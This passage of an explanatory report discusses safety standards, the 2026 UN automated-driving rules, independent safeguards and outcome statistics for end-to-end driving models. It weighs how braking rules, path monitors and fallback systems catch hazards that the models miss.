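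ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for machine-learned parts. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* describes it as setting objectives without prescribing methods, leaving developers to decide how to verify and quantify those objectives. It does require synthetic scenarios that reveal gaps in the data and the model and test how well the model generalises. Counterfactual edits would fit this requirement well. But a set of synthetic hazards with no harmless counterparts might also satisfy it, and a model that braked for everything would do well on that set.

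UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is also built around a safety case and largely lets the developer choose the tests. A manufacturer could use paired tests as evidence under any of these standards. Whether it has to show what its model relies on probably depends on how hard the assessor questions the argument. The published accounts of ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 describe no explicit requirement to show this.

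### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP story, reports that countries voted on the same rules under two treaties. Under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, a vehicle that one country approves can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are not party to that agreement and voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition.

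The rules under the 1958 agreement were not yet in force in October 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, numbered Regulation 185, to the agreement's parties on 30 July. It will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a June report by the Emirati news agency WAM, gave a wait of roughly one month, which does not fit this procedure.

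National rules may still differ. According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, one national regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions. The UN rules do not cover assisted driving, in which a human supervises the car. Several of the end-to-end systems that carmakers now sell are assisted-driving systems.

A manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and, according to WAM, that it drives at least as well as a competent human. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the main obligations in the parallel text under the 1998 agreement: a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after deployment, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. These summaries do not mention evidence of what a model relies on. Such evidence would belong in the safety case, because an authority could ask a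 manufacturer to show that good test results did not come from ego status.

Simulated tests would need particular care because a driving model may respond differently to rendered vehicles than to real ones. A June 2026 proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, would make manufacturers document the limits of each simulation tool they use. For paired tests, this should include whether the model's responses differ in this way. That is difficult to establish for hazards that are too dangerous to stage.

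A document from the UN forum's working group on artificial intelligence lists 23 risks, including black-box behaviour, unfamiliar data and insufficient test coverage, and matches each to standards such as ISO/PAS 8800. A requirement to test what a driving model relies on could come in the next round of amendments to the driving rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, intermediate drafts are due by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029.

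### Adding an independent safeguard

A manufacturer may not need to prove that the driving model responds to every hazard if another system catches the ones it misses. The chance that both fail is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{model misses}) \cdot P(\text{safeguard misses} \mid \text{model misses})$$

If a driving model and its safeguard each miss 1 percent of hazards independently, they both miss one hazard in 10,000. If the safeguard instead misses half of the hazards that the model misses, they both miss one in 200, even though the safeguard's overall accuracy is the same. A safety case therefore needs to include the safeguard's accuracy on the hazards that the model misses.

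The simplest safeguard is a separate obstacle detector with a braking rule. In tests by Ljungbergh and colleagues, braking for anything less than two seconds ahead prevented most collisions with stationary vehicles. The rule used the planners' own detectors, so a safeguard that shares a model's perception can still help if the model detects hazards but fails to act on them. It won't help if darkness, fog or an unfamiliar object causes the shared detector to fail. Radar or lidar would avoid some of these failures.

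A braking rule can also make driving worse. In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested LMDrive, an earlier driving VLA, with a rule that triggered emergency braking whenever a collision was less than two seconds away at current speeds. The car kept stopping for false alarms until the route timed out, and its average driving score across 16 simulated routes fell from 32.5 to 22.0 out of 100. The same warning time had worked for Ljungbergh and colleagues, but only in scenarios with a real threat. Paired tests are therefore as important for the safeguard as for the driving model.

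Other safeguards monitor the planned path. Li and colleagues also tested one that applies two rules. When the route command is to turn, the path must bend in that direction on the approach to the junction. When the car applies the throttle, it must start moving within about a second and a half. The car broke neither rule in 96 runs, although it completed less than half of its route on average and committed traffic infractions.

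The monitor would not help with the van at the junction. The command is to go straight, so the direction rule does not apply, and the throttle rule would trigger only once the car was pushing against the van.

When the researchers gave the model better text descriptions of nearby hazards, adding the monitor lowered its driving score by 4.7 points, even though the monitor never intervened. The monitor also limited steering and throttle at all times, and the researchers attribute the drop to the steering limit, which restricted sharp evasive turns. They did not repeat the test without the limit.

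*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes monitors that compare the planned path with the manoeuvre in the model's written reasoning. They could catch a plan to drive on when the written manoeuvre is a stop. But for the stopped vehicle facing along the lane, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it should stop in only about a tenth of its explanations. In most of the other cases, a plan to drive on might agree with the explanation, in which case the monitor would not flag it. The explanation and the path come from the same network and the same images, so they can easily share a mistake.

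*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes an NVIDIA design that runs an end-to-end model alongside a conventional rule-based system. An evaluator monitors confidence and switches to the rule-based system when it drops. This could work well when the model is in unfamiliar surroundings. However, a model that gives the van little weight may assign full confidence to its plan to drive on, so the evaluator would never switch. It would be safer to let the rule-based system check every plan for obstacles, whatever the model's confidence.

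Choosing the safest of several planned paths has a similar limit. Cercola and colleagues report that in 21.5 percent of their real scenes, all six of Alpamayo 1.5's sampled paths ran into the object, so there was no safe one to choose. (This is hard to reconcile with their figure of 2.5 percent of all plans for what appear to be the same scenes.)

Their own method changes the path while the decoder is still generating it. It adds a penalty for going beyond a safe stopping point, which pushes each refinement step towards braking. This removed the 13 collisions in the must-brake scenes, but the simulator supplied the obstacle's exact position, and the penalty was always active. On the 273 recorded moments, the method made the length of the planned path depend mostly on the distance to the object. They present this as a restored link between hazard and action, but most of those objects were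 parked at the kerb, so the car was probably stopping for vehicles it should have driven past.

A practical version would have to find the obstacle itself. Cercola and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the obstacle's presence and position from Alpamayo 1.5's visual tokens. At simulated sites not used in the network's training, the share of plans that ran into the obstacle fell from 65.0 to 11.7 percent with these estimates, and to 6.0 percent with the exact position. In a different simulator, the network could no longer distinguish scenes with a hazard from those without. Retraining on the new images helped, but the network still distinguished vehicles from empty road more easily than stopped vehicles from moving ones. The driving model similarly tends to describe stationary cars as moving, and the distinction between stopped and moving vehicles matters most for the van.

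### Do only the outcomes matter?

Some would argue that driving models should be judged on whether they drive safely, and that testing which visual cues they rely on is unnecessary. Examiners license human drivers without checking which cues they use, and a shortcut that never fails in the car's operating conditions does no harm to other road users. Tests of reliance also depend on constructed scenes, and the failures they find may be rare on real roads. Cercola and colleagues tested only synthetic hazards and did not estimate how often such collisions would occur in traffic.

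Real driving data also include situations that no test plan anticipates. Tesla reports about 5.1 million miles per major collision with its supervised end-to-end system engaged, compared with about 0.7 million for the US benchmark. If the system itself accounted for this sevenfold difference, evidence that its planner was weakly grounded would be more a reason for curiosity than alarm.

Nebot and Berrio Perez consider these figures indicative but not definitive. The benchmark includes many older cars without modern safety features, and drivers choose when and where to use the system. The advantage shrinks from 7 times to 1.7 times when the comparison is with Teslas driven manually using active safety features. The figures also reflect the human supervisor's interventions, since a journey still counts as safe if the model fails to respond to a van and the driver brakes.

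Outcome data also accumulate slowly. US roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven, so by the $3/n$ rule, a new system would need about 300 million miles without a death to support a claim that it is safer. A large fleet can cover that distance, but only after the manufacturer has deployed it. A major update may also change what the model relies on, which would make miles from earlier versions weaker evidence about the new one.

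More fundamentally, averages can hide a rare but consistent failure. Suppose a model always fails to respond to one kind of obstacle, which a car meets once every 50 million miles. At Tesla's reported rate, a fleet has about ten major collisions in that distance, so this failure would add one more. An analyst would need about 400 collisions, or 2 billion miles of driving, to distinguish this 10 percent increase from chance, and by then the model would have hit that kind of obstacle about 40 times.

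Investigators would probably notice the pattern earlier by examining individual crashes. Near misses, harsh braking and interventions by the supervisor happen more often than collisions, so tracking them, as Nebot and Berrio Perez recommend, could reveal the pattern even sooner. These records are most useful when combined with paired tests. When a supervisor brakes for a stopped van, engineers can reconstruct the scene, run the model once with the van in the lane and once with it on the shoulder, and find out whether the car would have stopped by itself.
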